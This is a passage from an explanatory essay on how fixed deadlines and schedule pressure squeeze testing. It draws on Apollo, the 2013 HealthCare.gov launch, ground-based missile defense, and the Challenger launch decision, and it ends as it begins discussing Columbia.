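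Several of the board's findings suggest haste. When the contractor delivered the spacecraft, 113 significant engineering changes were still outstanding, and engineers later ordered another 623. Staff received 209 pages of revisions to the test procedure the evening before the test. The board concluded that the late revisions had not contributed to the fire but had left people too little time to learn the procedure.

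The board did not blame Kennedy's date, though an unfinished spacecraft and a last-minute procedure are what one would expect from *schedule pressure*, the push on staff and managers to keep a date despite problems in the work. But the oxygen cabin was an older choice, made largely to save weight and complexity, and crews had flown with it safely in Mercury and Gemini. That record probably made the danger easier to overlook. A later deadline might have led to a better-built spacecraft without changing the decision to fill the cabin with oxygen.

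No American flew in space again until Apollo 7 in October 1968, more than 20 months after the fire. Engineers replaced flammable materials, fitted a hatch that opened outward in seconds, and added nitrogen to the cabin air on the launch pad. NASA estimates that the fire delayed the schedule by more than a year. NASA could not have kept a promise to land in 1967, but at the time of the fire the end of the decade was still almost three years away.

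The lander was late too. The same analysis identifies it as the part that set the pace, since no lunar module capable of landing was ready until the summer of 1969. Its designers had technical problems that more money would not have solved. If the lander did set the pace, the command module, where the fire happened, had slack in its schedule, and some of the time spent rebuilding it did not delay the program. The lander also needed changes after the fire, so only part of its delay was independent of the fire.

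### Sending Apollo 8 to the Moon

In the summer of 1968 the first lunar module meant to carry a crew reached Florida with a long list of faults. NASA had planned to test it with the command module in Earth orbit that December, but it clearly would not be ready. In August, George Low, who had led the early study group and now managed the Apollo spacecraft, proposed that the next crew go to the Moon without it.

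Sending Apollo 8 to the Moon without a lander kept the program moving while the lander was being finished, and it tested navigation, communications and the command module at lunar distance months earlier than planned. American intelligence also suggested that the Soviet Union might soon send a cosmonaut around the Moon. In September 1968 an uncrewed Soviet spacecraft, Zond 5, looped around it and returned with live tortoises. The lander's delay was itself a reason to change the plan, but the Soviet threat made the change easier for senior officials to accept.

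Webb was in Vienna when he heard the proposal to send a crew to lunar orbit, and at first he was appalled. The most recent Saturn V had malfunctioned, and no crew had ever flown on one. The command module had a single main engine to bring it home, and without a lander attached, the crew would have no backup engine or lifeboat. (Apollo 13's crew survived in 1970 by using their lander this way.) NASA prepared for the flight in August 1968 but did not decide whether to fly until Apollo 7, the first crewed test of the rebuilt command module, had succeeded. It announced the lunar flight in November. Apollo 8 left on December 21 and circled the Moon ten times.

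The decision changed the order of the tests, and NASA gave up the margin of safety on one flight, but it still tested the lander. Apollo 9 flew the lunar module in Earth orbit in March 1969, and Apollo 10 took it close to the lunar surface in May.

### Did the date cause the success?

Money is one good alternative to the deadline as an explanation for Apollo's success. The Planetary Society argues that Apollo had "the money it needed when it needed it", with spending peaking in 1966, three years before the landing, and that few NASA programs since have had similar support. Artemis, NASA's current program to return to the Moon, is projected to spend a little over a third as much as Apollo did up to its first landing, according to Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*. But the deadline helped NASA administrator James Webb get the money, so the effects of the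 two are hard to separate.

Apollo also built on work that had already begun. The historian John Logsdon stresses that the idea of a lunar landing predated May 1961, and in *Planning for a Lunar Journey* he describes Kennedy as approving existing plans. NASA was developing the large F-1 engine before Kennedy took office, and its study group had found that a landing required no new inventions. Kennedy's advisers chose the goal because it looked achievable. Leaders can't expect the same result if they set a date for something engineers don't yet know how to do.

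The third explanation is the Cold War consensus. Webb told Kennedy in 1962 that the House had approved NASA's program on a unanimous roll call. By the following summer the consensus was weakening, and by 1969 spending was 28 percent below its peak. But the program needed strong support mainly while it was building rockets, factories and launch pads, and it had bought most of those by the time support faded.

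These explanations show why the United States could land on the Moon around 1970, but they explain the July 1969 date less well. Mueller had a forecast of a 1971 landing with the same rockets and roughly the same money, and a program without a deadline could have accepted it. He cut test flights to meet the deadline. This suggests that the deadline brought the landing forward by perhaps two years, although the forecast was only an estimate.

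In August 1964 the Soviet leadership also approved a date for a Moon landing, 1967 or 1968, close to the anniversary that had worried Congressman King. Soviet engineers had started years after the Americans, with less money and with rival design bureaus competing for it. To save time and money, they never fired the complete first stage of their Moon rocket, the N1, on the ground before launching it. All four N1 launches, between 1969 and 1972, failed while the first stage was still burning.

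## How a fixed end date cuts into testing

Soviet engineers deliberately skipped the ground test of the N1's first stage. More often, a program loses test time because earlier work runs late and the launch date stays fixed.

### The arithmetic of lost test time

Suppose a plan gives a share *t* of its time to testing and the remaining 1 − *t* to requirements, design and construction. The earlier work overruns by a fraction *s*. If the end date is fixed and the plan has no schedule reserve, the overrun comes entirely out of testing:

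share of test time lost = *s*(1 − *t*) / *t*

A 24-month plan might allow 18 months for the earlier work and six for testing. If the end date is fixed, a modest 20 percent overrun in the earlier work adds 3.6 months and leaves 2.4 for testing, a loss of 60 percent. Each 1 percent of overrun cuts testing time by 3 percent because the earlier work is three times as long, so an overrun of a third would leave no time for testing.

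Suppose testers find and fix half of the remaining defects every two months. After six months, 12.5 percent of the original defects remain. After 2.4 months, about 43.5 percent remain (0.5^1.2). If a system enters testing with 200 defects, cutting testing from six months to 2.4 means it launches with about 87 defects instead of 25.

That assumes instant repairs. If every repair takes a month, including the retest, then any defect found in the last month is still in the product at release. The full test period leaves 18 percent of the defects in place, and the shortened one leaves 62 percent.

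Real defects don't disappear at such a steady rate. A team can also test components while it builds them, so an overrun mostly threatens the tests of the whole system, which can't start until the last component arrives.

Cutting scope can recover the lost time if the team does it early enough. Dropping a sixth of the features at the start shortens the work before testing from 18 months to 15. The same 20 percent overrun then brings it back to 18, which still leaves six months for testing. If the team drops those features after the programmers have written them, it has less to test but can't recover the months spent writing them. The managers of HealthCare.gov made most of their cuts in the last six weeks.

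### What the health law fixed

The Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law of March 2010, required every state to have an online marketplace for private insurance by January 1, 2014. The federal government had to run the marketplace in any state that chose not to build one. The fullest account of how the federal effort went is *HealthCare.gov*, a 2016 case study by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG). The study draws on interviews with 86 officials, staff and contractors and a search of about 2.5 million documents. The interviews took place after the website failed, so some people may have remembered more doubts than they voiced at the time, but the emails and status reports were written during the project.

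The law let the department set the enrollment period, and the department issued a rule opening it on October 1, 2013. Only Congress could have changed the January date, and the House voted more than 60 times in six years to change or repeal the law. The department could have amended its own rule to move the October date. It had first planned to open the site on July 1, 2013, and changed the date to October in mid-2012. It later moved the start of the third enrollment period from October 1 to November 1, 2015, partly to finish building new features. Yet HHS OIG found that some staff and contractors believed the law itself required the website to work by October 1.

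The site could have opened somewhat later. People originally had until December 15 to choose a plan that would start on January 1, so even with a six-week delay they would have had a month.

The administration did postpone other parts of the law. In July 2013 the Treasury delayed the penalties on larger employers that don't offer insurance by a year. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the HHS agency building the website, delayed the online marketplace for small businesses from October to November 2013 and then by another year. The individual marketplace was harder to postpone, because from January 2014 the law required most people to have insurance, and many could afford it only with the subsidies the marketplace handled.

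Politics also made the launch of HealthCare.gov harder to delay. Some HHS and CMS staff feared that missing the date would help the campaign in Congress to repeal the Affordable Care Act. Because the White House had publicly committed to October 1, CGI Federal, the contractor building the core of the site, never asked for more time. CMS held no formal discussion of a delay between January and October 2013.

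### Late rules and late requirements

CMS hired CGI Federal on September 30, 2011, two years before HealthCare.gov was due to launch on October 1, 2013. If CMS had kept the last quarter of that time for testing, programmers would have had to finish around April 1, 2013.

CMS was still deciding what the federal marketplace site should do, and it did not know how many states the site would serve. In 2010 the prevailing view among HHS leaders was that as few as eight states would use it. The department postponed the states' deadline for deciding several times, finally to December 14, 2012, and 36 states ended up on the site. An HHS official told investigators that CMS had to build the functions whether one state joined or fifty, but the expected scale kept changing by a factor of ten.

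The rules were late too. One contractor said they "slowed to a trickle" while the administration waited for the Supreme Court, which upheld most of the law on June 28, 2012, four months before the presidential election. In December 2013, journalists citing current and former officials reported that the White House had held back contentious rules, including some for the health law, until after the vote. The administration denied that the election had determined the timing. HHS OIG describes other causes, including policy disagreements, efforts to give the states more flexibility, and a slow approval process in which White House staff paid close attention to details. Emails show staff frustrated by a discussion of whether official documents should say "nationwide health insurance" or just "health insurance".

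If the press reports are right, officials cut into the project's time for political reasons, first by holding back the rules and then by refusing to move the launch date. The published dates can't confirm this, since an argument over a rule could have delayed it as long as the election did. In February 2013, CMS settled the benefits that every health plan had to include. It finalized the application form, which every customer would have to fill in, on April 30, a month after testing should have begun.

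CGI Federal had been warning CMS in weekly reports since February 2012 that late requirements were affecting the schedule. CMS still changed the look of the site long after programming had begun, and decided late whether one member of a family or all of them had to verify their identity. CGI Federal used agile development, in which programmers build and test software in small pieces, often two weeks at a time. This method suits projects whose requirements are unclear at first, but here it also made changing their minds easier for officials.

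CGI Federal made its own mistakes. In August 2013 CMS staff visited its developers and found them working from outdated versions of the code and changing parts of the system without checking how the changes affected the rest. Some of the faults this caused took weeks to trace. Better requirements would not have prevented these mistakes, although a rushed team is more likely to make them.

CMS received 18 formal warnings about the project between July 2011 and July 2013. An outside reviewer's critical technical reports reached only the technical staff, while a management consultancy's recommendations reached only senior officials. Bad news also became so common that people stopped reacting to it. In July 2013, CGI Federal failed to deliver a fairly simple tool for creating accounts in advance, which CMS had requested only in May. CMS found 105 defects in the tool a week after it was due.

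### Testing in the last weeks

CMS had 51 of its own staff on the project in July 2013. In August it added 60 more, who needed time to learn the system, but the existing staff had little time to explain it.

In late August officials also reduced the site to the functions they considered essential, which were taking an application, determining eligibility and letting the customer choose a plan. They postponed the Spanish-language site. On September 20 they dropped a tool for browsing plans before applying, because tests showed that it gave inaccurate information.

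That last cut may have made another problem worse. The contractor that built the account system had assumed that people could browse without an account, so it planned for fewer visitors. CMS later said that the browsing tool would have required an account anyway. Either way, the contractor did not know that every visitor would go through its system. Testing the whole site under realistic traffic could have exposed the misunderstanding.

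CMS never completed an end-to-end test, in which testers take imaginary customers through every step from creating an account to enrolling, because the components arrived too late. "You can't test what is not built," one contractor told the investigators. The technical team considered an on-time launch more important than finding and fixing performance problems, and one official described the launch as a test. CMS had repaired earlier programs after they opened, including the Medicare prescription drug benefit, though it had also opened that program's website three weeks late.

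On September 26, five days before the launch, CMS ran a limited performance test and found that the site could handle far fewer simultaneous users than planned. Officials went straight to the company that supplied the computing capacity and asked it to double that capacity within 72 hours. The company rented planes to bring in equipment meant for other customers. By September 29 testers reported a much higher limit, but extra servers couldn't fix inefficient software. After the launch CMS discovered that some operations queried the database more than 100 times when one or two queries would have been enough.

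Federal systems also need a security approval called an authorization to operate. The senior official who signs it accepts the remaining risk, so it is a form of go/no-go decision. Two major components of HealthCare.gov had full three-year authorizations. But on September 24 CMS's chief information security officer objected that the core system didn't reasonably meet the agency's security requirements, citing a lack of testing.

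The agency's chief information officer normally signs these documents, but because of the objection, the leaders of CMS decided that someone more senior should do it. On September 27 the head of CMS signed a six-month interim authorization, which required CMS to monitor the system continuously and complete the security tests after the launch. CMS did more tests in December and issued a full one-year authorization in March 2014. CMS accepted this risk openly and in writing, which it did not do for the missing end-to-end test. But the head of CMS was closer to the White House than the chief information officer was, and less involved in the technical work.

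### The launch and the repair

About 250,000 people were using HealthCare.gov at the same time on October 1, five times as many as CMS had expected. The site began failing within two hours of opening. Six people managed to choose a plan on the first day. The federal government also shut down that morning because Congress had not passed a budget, and for 16 days the CMS offices running the marketplace worked with about a third of their staff.

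Three weeks after the launch, HHS appointed a new manager, and the White House recruited engineers from technology companies. CMS hired a contractor to coordinate all the others, as advisers had suggested before the launch. An engineer recalled that at first the team often learned from CNN that the site was down. CMS combined several command centers into one and bought software to monitor the site.

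The administration set another fixed date when it promised that HealthCare.gov would work for most users by the end of November. The CMS managers doing the repairs learned of the date only after officials had chosen it, but according to press reports it was based on assurances from the engineers. The site was working 42 percent of the time in early November and more than 90 percent by the end of the month. By then it could handle 35,000 simultaneous users without crashing, still a small fraction of the launch-day crowd, and a virtual waiting room held back any users beyond that limit. About 1.2 million people had chosen a plan by December 28, and HHS OIG reports a total of 5.4 million by the end of the first enrollment period in March 2014.

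The program met its main goal for the year despite the launch, but final enrollment alone doesn't show whether launching on time was right. During the two months of repairs, the public in effect did the missing testing. Some work stayed unfinished for much longer. In February 2014 the system could not resolve 2.6 million discrepancies in applicants' information, such as a stated income that didn't match government records. CMS was still completing the automated system for paying insurers in early 2016.

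The estimated value of the six main contracts rose from $464 million to $824 million by early 2014. Part of the increase paid for requirements nobody knew at the start. But CMS had agreed to pay CGI Federal's costs plus a fixed fee, so the government also paid for the hours the company spent correcting defects.

### The deadline or the management?

HHS OIG counts the fixed deadline among the conditions that put the project at high risk of failure, along with its technical complexity and uncertainty about its mission, scope and funding. It puts more weight on management, and judges the lack of clear leadership to be the most serious failing. Staff named four different divisions when investigators asked which part of CMS had been in charge.

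The second enrollment period supports this view. It also had a fixed start date, November 15, 2014, and CMS had to add a way for existing customers to renew. This time officials met in April and cut about half of the requested features. They banned new code after October 7, except for repairs, which left more than five weeks for end-to-end testing. They also tried a new application form on a small group of customers first, which can limit the damage from undiscovered faults. The second period opened without a system outage.

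The comparison isn't entirely fair, because by 2014 CMS had a working website, experienced engineers and a recent public failure to learn from. Still, it shows that a team can test adequately before a fixed date if managers give up features early enough.

Poor management explains most of the overrun *s* in the formula, and the fixed date explains why that overrun shortened testing. With the same managers and a movable date, CMS could have opened a working website late. But it might also have used up the extra time without finishing testing. CMS had already gained three months by moving the launch from July to October 2013, and it still didn't finish testing. A later date would have helped only if someone had reserved the added time for testing and had the authority to stop new requirements. Measuring how much deadlines matter in general requires comparing many projects.

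### Concurrency and missile defense

Concurrency, the overlapping of development and production, can protect a date without shortening any test. The tests stay in the plan but happen after production has started, so a fault discovered late affects everything already built. Roughly:

expected cost of refitting = chance of a serious design fault × units built before the test finds it × cost of refitting each one

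Consider a program that builds 20 units before the test, with a 50 percent chance of a fault and a refit cost of $15 million per unit (invented figures). Its expected refit cost is $150 million. If it built only two units before the test, the expected cost would be $15 million. These figures leave out the time during which the deployed units may not work.

Engineers could repair HealthCare.gov once for all its users, and its faults were obvious within hours. But crews have to take each missile interceptor out of its silo to refit it, and a fault may stay hidden until a flight test or an attack.

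In December 2002 President George W. Bush ordered the military to field a defense against long-range missiles in 2004. The main part was the Ground-based Midcourse Defense system. Its interceptors are rockets carrying a "kill vehicle", which separates in space, steers itself into an incoming warhead and destroys it on impact. Bush stood for re-election in 2004, and critics suspected that the election was the reason for the date. His administration cited the missile threat from countries such as North Korea. The public record doesn't show which consideration determined the year, but the engineering consequences were the same either way.

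The program developed the technology while it was designing, testing, manufacturing and installing the system, according to an account from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. This quickly produced a limited defense of five interceptors and a fire control system. It also led to unexpected costs, delays, testing problems and poor performance, and the Missile Defense Agency later had to extensively refit and refurbish the early interceptors.

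The most important test the missile defense program put off was a trial of the deployed interceptor against a real target. Six days before Bush's announcement, an older test version had failed because the kill vehicle didn't separate from its booster. The program did not try to hit a target again for two years, and in that time it began installing interceptors in Alaska. In the next two attempts, in December 2004 and February 2005, the interceptor did not leave its silo. An interceptor of the deployed type first hit a target in September 2006.

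GAO's *Defense Acquisitions*, a 2006 review of the Missile Defense Agency's progress, found that acceleration had put equipment in the field sooner than planned, but less of it. In fiscal 2005 the contractors for seven parts of the wider missile defense program went over budget by about $458 million, or 14 percent, mostly in developing the ground-based system.

The agency then repeated the approach with a newer interceptor, and engineers discovered a design problem after production had begun. According to Defense Daily, GAO reported that the cost of the flight tests needed to confirm that the interceptor worked had risen from $236 million to about $1 billion. That figure does not include repairs to the interceptors already in the ground.

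The system failed three intercept tests in a row, two in 2010 and one in 2013, and Congress demanded a plan for fixing it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Pentagon delivered the plan seven months late, and GAO said it lacked the detail Congress needed to judge it. The defense secretary had announced in March 2013 that the number of interceptors would grow from 30 to 44 by the end of 2017, according to GAO. The agency therefore had to meet a new date with a design that had not yet passed an intercept test.

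*More Problems with U.S. Missile Defense Interceptors*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the program, cites a Los Angeles Times report of a flaw in the small thrusters that steer the kill vehicle. The flaw affected all 33 interceptors then deployed and eight more in production. The group says the Missile Defense Agency chose not to fix these thrusters, to stay on schedule. The agency answered that it could make up for lower reliability by firing more interceptors at each target.

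The benefit of firing several interceptors at each warhead depends on why interceptors fail. If each has a 50 percent chance of hitting and failures are independent, four of them have a 1 − 0.5^4 = 94 percent chance of stopping a warhead. But interceptors of the same design share its flaws. If there is a 30 percent chance that a common fault makes all of them miss, four interceptors stop the warhead only 0.7 × 94 = 66 percent of the time, and firing more cannot raise that above 70 percent. Firing four at each warhead would also use up a stock of 30 after seven warheads. Only testing can find a common fault, so postponing tests is a poor choice.

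The case for early deployment is stronger than this record suggests. Even a 66 percent chance of stopping a nuclear warhead is far better than none. North Korea tested a long-range missile in July 2006. It failed within a minute, but nobody could have known in 2002 that it would. If the program had finished testing before deploying, it might have had nothing in place that summer. An enemy might also hesitate to rely on a missile that the United States had some chance of shooting down. The system also improved. In March 2019 the agency launched two interceptors at a single long-range target for the first time and hit it, according to a photo caption in Defense Daily's *GAO Sees MDA Improvements But Still Wary Of NGI*.

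This argument is convincing for the first few interceptors. They gave the country some protection against a small attack and gave engineers real equipment to learn from, and there were few of them to refit. The argument is much weaker for the dozens that followed, because each additional interceptor with the same untested design added less protection and another refit to the work. It also assumes that leaders know how unreliable the system is. A president who believes the defense works 94 percent of the time might take risks in a crisis that he would avoid if he thought the figure was 66 percent.

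By 2024 the United States had more than 40 interceptors in Alaska and California, according to GAO's *Missile Defense* (2024). The Pentagon had canceled a redesigned kill vehicle in 2019 and started work on a completely new interceptor, which it wanted to field by 2028. Defense News' *Next gen homeland defense interceptor plans are risky watchdog says* (2024) reported that Congress was pressing for an earlier date and that the competing companies thought they could deliver the first interceptors about a year sooner. The program again planned to overlap design with production, this time to begin flight tests earlier. That is a better reason for the overlap than filling silos by a certain year, provided the factory builds only as many interceptors as the tests need.

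## How schedule pressure reaches a launch decision

Lost test time causes harm only when someone approves a launch. At HealthCare.gov, the head of CMS knew that security testing was unfinished and accepted the risk in writing. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. The senior NASA officials who could have stopped the launch did not know that the booster contractor's engineers had advised against it the night before.

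### Twenty-four flights a year

The shuttle's managers were trying to reach a flight rate rather than meet an end date like Apollo's. NASA had promoted the shuttle as routine, economical transport, which it could be only if it flew often. On July 4, 1982, the day the test flights ended, President Reagan announced that the program's first priority was to become "fully operational and cost-effective". One early plan called for a mission every week, and by 1985 NASA was aiming for 24 a year by 1990.

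NASA flew nine space shuttle missions in 1985 and scheduled 15 for 1986. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) concluded that nine had already strained the program and that it probably could not have managed 15.

A target launch rate acts as a recurring deadline. Launches are about 40 days apart at nine flights a year and 15 days apart at 24, so a three-week problem can be fixed between launches at the lower rate but delays other missions at the higher one.

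NASA didn't fully fund the higher flight rate. In October 1985 it cut $83.3 million from the $285.3 million that managers in Houston said they needed for orbiter logistics, including spare parts. Of the roughly 300 parts Challenger needed for its last mission, technicians took 45 from other orbiters, which meant handling the equipment twice. The two crew simulators could support at most 12 to 15 flights a year. At the Kennedy Space Center, many contract employees worked 72 hours a week or more, and fatigue contributed to a serious incident with the liquid oxygen supply during another shuttle's countdown on January 6, 1986.

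Crew training came last in the preparations, as testing did at HealthCare.gov, so earlier delays left less time for it. The astronaut Henry Hartsfield told the investigators that somebody would soon have had to demand a delay because a crew wasn't trained.

Politicians affected the schedule more directly by flying as passengers. NASA added Senator Jake Garn to one flight in 1985 and Representative Bill Nelson to another, each time late enough to disrupt planning. Leonard Nicholson, a manager in Houston, said that his staff had complained about late changes but that the political side was "so overwhelming that our concerns do not carry much weight".

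Flights were also coming too quickly for engineers to learn from one before the next. NASA held Challenger's main readiness review on January 15, while another shuttle was still in orbit. Four days later inspectors finished examining that shuttle's boosters and found heat damage in one of the joints.

### A known fault in the booster joints

The Utah company Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters in segments. Workers in Florida connected the segments at "field joints," and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the hot gas inside. If the first ring leaked, the second was supposed to hold, but pressure in the motor could open the gap enough for the second ring to lose contact. In December 1982 NASA classified the joint as a part that had no backup and could destroy the vehicle if it failed. The following March, officials waived the rule that required a backup.

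Inspectors had found erosion on a field-joint O-ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, and such damage became common from February 1984. One cause was the leak test, in which testers blew air into the joint to check the seal. At higher pressure, the air made holes in the protective putty that could let hot gas reach the ring. After NASA raised the pressure for the field joints, more than half of the missions had damage there, according to the Rogers Commission. Thiokol and NASA kept the higher pressure because a test at lower pressure could miss a ring that wasn't sealing.

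Thiokol calculated that gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a laboratory ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed, a margin of about 5 percent. Then, on a mission in April 1985, gas eroded 0.171 inches of a ring in a different joint, at the nozzle. That ring had never sealed, and the gas had reached the second ring.

Lawrence Mulloy managed the shuttle's boosters at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. In July 1985 he imposed a "launch constraint" over damage to the boosters' O-ring seals, meaning that the problem should hold up flights until engineers had resolved it or shown why it would not recur. He waived the constraint for the next six missions, and he testified that it was also in force, and waived, for Challenger's final flight. By then NASA's tracking system listed the problem as closed. Marshall had asked Thiokol, which made the boosters, to propose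 closing it, although the company was still working on a fix. Somebody recorded the proposal as a decision, which Mulloy called an error. The Thiokol engineer Brian Russell said he had recommended closure "because I was asked to do it."

The warnings became shorter as they moved up to NASA headquarters. In February 1985, after the coldest launch so far, Thiokol's analysis cited low temperature as a factor in the joint damage. Reviewers at Marshall received an 18-page version, but reviewers at headquarters received one page that did not mention temperature. In August 1985, however, Thiokol and Marshall gave headquarters officials a detailed history of the damage and concluded that it was safe to keep flying. The commission thought that briefing should have led NASA to fix the joint before the next flight.

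### The night of January 27

High winds stopped a launch attempt on January 27, and NASA rescheduled for 9:38 the next morning. Forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time. On the coldest previous launch, the O-rings had been at 53°F.

Engineers at Thiokol met that afternoon and called Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative for the boosters in Florida. He asked for a proper presentation and said the launch temperature should be an engineering decision. In a first conference call, at 5:45 p.m. Eastern time, Thiokol suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, understood this as advice to delay and wanted to alert the shuttle program's manager, Arnold Aldrich. His boss, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol had only raised questions that needed more discussion, and he decided not to take the matter higher.

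The main call began at 8:45 p.m., with Thiokol's charts arriving by fax. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, explained that a ring has to move into place within a fraction of a second at ignition, and that moving cold rubber into place is like pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. In Thiokol's tests of how quickly the rubber springs back, the ring stayed in contact with the metal at 100°F as the gap widened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

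Boisjoly's evidence from flights was less clear. The 53°F launch had left jet-black soot behind two of the rings, but a launch at 75°F had also left some. When someone asked him to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, then presented the recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F.

George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the contractor's advice but would not launch against it. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a flight, after 24 missions without it. Witnesses in Florida heard him ask whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. He told the Rogers Commission that the quotation was out of context, but agreed that he might have used some of those words.

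Thiokol asked for five minutes in private and took about thirty. Witnesses disagree about whose idea the break was. McDonald testified in the Rogers Commission hearings that Thiokol "was directed to reassess all the data", while Mulloy denied giving any such direction. During the break Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch, and by Boisjoly's account no engineer spoke in favor of it. Jerald Mason, the senior executive present, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided in favor of launching, reasoning that a ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far and that the second ring would hold if the first did not.

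At about 11 p.m. Thiokol recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke. McDonald, in the room with Mulloy and Reinartz, kept arguing for a delay and said he wouldn't want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved the launch.

Half an hour later Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about the weather facing the booster recovery ships. They didn't mention the O-rings, which Mulloy considered a resolved problem that belonged to his own level of management. Neither Aldrich nor Jesse Moore, the head of spaceflight in Washington, knew of Thiokol's objection when Challenger lifted off at 11:38 a.m., with the joints at about 31°F. James Thomas, the launch director, later testified that he would not have launched if he had known.

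The data could have made a better case than the engineers did. That night the group compared the temperatures only of flights with damage, which showed no pattern. The commission added the flights without damage. All four launches at 63°F or below had damaged field joints, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that seven damaged flights out of 24 would include all four of the coldest is

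C(20,3) / C(24,7) = 1,140 / 346,104 ≈ 0.3 percent

or about one in 300. Choosing the dividing line after seeing the results exaggerates this somewhat. Still, it is much stronger evidence than two sooty launches, one cold and one warm, and NASA and Thiokol already had every number in it.

### Proving that it is unsafe

Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that its motors were ready. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He did not notice the change until days later.

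This matters because evidence is often too weak to prove either case. If engineers believe the joint has a 10 percent chance of failing, they can't show that it is safe, so under the normal rule the launch waits. They also can't show that it will fail, so under the reversed rule the launch goes ahead. Since the evidence is the same, the person who sets the rule in effect makes the decision. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that the engineers could not have correctly proved that the cold would make all six field joints leak, because only one failed.

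The same thing happened the next morning with different people. Ice covered parts of the launch tower, and representatives of Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told Aldrich that they could not assure NASA it was safe to fly. Aldrich did not take this as an objection. The commission agreed that Rockwell had been ambiguous, but it also thought NASA appeared to be making a contractor prove that a launch was unsafe. The ice played no part in the accident, but the episode suggests that this reversal of the burden of proof was not due only to one impatient manager.

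### Did the White House want the launch for the State of the Union?

Challenger launched on January 28, 1986, with Christa McAuliffe, a New Hampshire schoolteacher, aboard. Reagan was due to give his State of the Union address that evening, and a rumor soon spread that the White House had wanted McAuliffe in orbit before the speech.

*Selfishness Played a Role in the Shuttle Disaster*, an April 1986 opinion column in the Los Angeles Times, quotes a January 8 NASA memorandum that proposed a passage for Reagan's State of the Union address. Reagan would have told the country that McAuliffe was in orbit while he spoke, on "the ultimate field trip". The flight was then scheduled for about a week before the address. After several postponements, January 28 was the last day it could launch in time. The column reports that the White House denied applying pressure and that the columnist's own sources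 supported the denial. It argues that NASA put the pressure on itself.

The Rogers Commission questioned everyone with a key role in the decision to launch Challenger, and all of them swore that nobody outside had intervened. It also investigated a rumor that the crew would be linked live to Reagan's State of the Union address. It found no such plan, since NASA didn't schedule broadcasts from a crew in the first 48 hours. This doesn't settle whether the memorandum added pressure to launch, because Reagan could have mentioned McAuliffe without speaking to her.

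Two details count against the theory that the speech was the motive. A launch on the afternoon of January 28, as Thiokol first suggested, would still have come before the speech, though the 53°F limit it proposed on the night of January 27 might have ruled out the whole day. Moore and Aldrich, the officials most likely to have heard from the White House, never learned of Thiokol's objection. Any pressure from the White House would have had to reach Mulloy, Hardy or Reinartz some other way, and no witness described that.

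No one has proved that those three knew of the proposed passage or cared about it. Sworn denials can't settle what someone was thinking, but the accusers have offered no better evidence. American Heritage's *Did The White House Trigger The Challenger Catastrophe?* (2024), for instance, is a short comment that calls for the White House logs to be examined but offers no evidence of a message.

### Deliberate pressure and normalization of deviance

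The commission did find pressure within the program. It concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer". Boisjoly had warned in July 1985 that NASA might give the contract to a competitor if Thiokol didn't solve the O-ring problem. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, says the commission faulted managers who knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous.

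The sociologist Diane Vaughan disputed that managers had knowingly gambled to keep a schedule. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published ten years after the accident, she described a process she called the normalization of deviance. Engineers and managers found damage that the design did not allow for, analyzed it, and judged it acceptable. When the next flight survived, they came to see that damage as normal and slightly worse damage as a small step. Most of these decisions followed NASA's procedures, and by January 1986 the request to stop looked irregular.

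The reviews from 1984 and 1985 fit this account well. Reviewers repeatedly accepted erosion because it was within past experience, even as the erosion got worse. Feynman compared this reasoning to Russian roulette. When disasters are rare, a safe flight is weak evidence of safety. If each flight had a 4 percent chance of disaster, the shuttle would still have completed its first 24 missions safely about 38 percent of the time (0.96^24). At the usual 95 percent confidence level, 24 successes cannot rule out a risk of about 12 percent per flight.

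Vaughan's account explains the managers' behavior better than that of the engineers closest to the joint. In July 1985 Boisjoly wrote to Lund that if the nozzle damage recurred in a field joint, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held, and lives could be lost. In October Robert Ebeling, another Thiokol engineer, wrote "HELP!" at the start of a report on the team trying to fix the seals and complained of constant delays. He believed by then that Thiokol should stop shipping motors, but he admitted to the commission that he had not told the right people. So some engineers had stopped accepting the fault, but their warnings did not change the decision.

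The two explanations are compatible if schedule pressure acted mostly before January 27. Thompson had advised in August 1985 that some permanent fixes would take several years. NASA could hardly consider waiting for them when it planned 15 and then 24 flights a year, so it flew while it looked for a solution, and each flight made the risk look smaller. When the warning came, nobody had to order a launch, because the managers in charge had already spent two years learning to accept O-ring damage. If that is right, replacing a few ruthless managers would not have been enough, and NASA also needed someone who was not responsible for the flight schedule and had the power to stop a launch.

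### Columbia and February 19, 2004

In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, to a fault it had known about since the first shuttle flight. A piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank during launch on January 16 and damaged the left wing. The orbiter broke up on its return on February 1, killing seven astronauts.

The shuttle's design rules did not allow the external tank to shed any debris. But Columbia needed more than 300 new tiles after its first mission, in 1981, and shuttles came home with an average of 143 dents in their heat protection. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how NASA came to treat foam falling from the tank as a maintenance problem instead of a danger. Large pieces had come off the left bipod ramp on about 10 percent of the flights with usable pictures.

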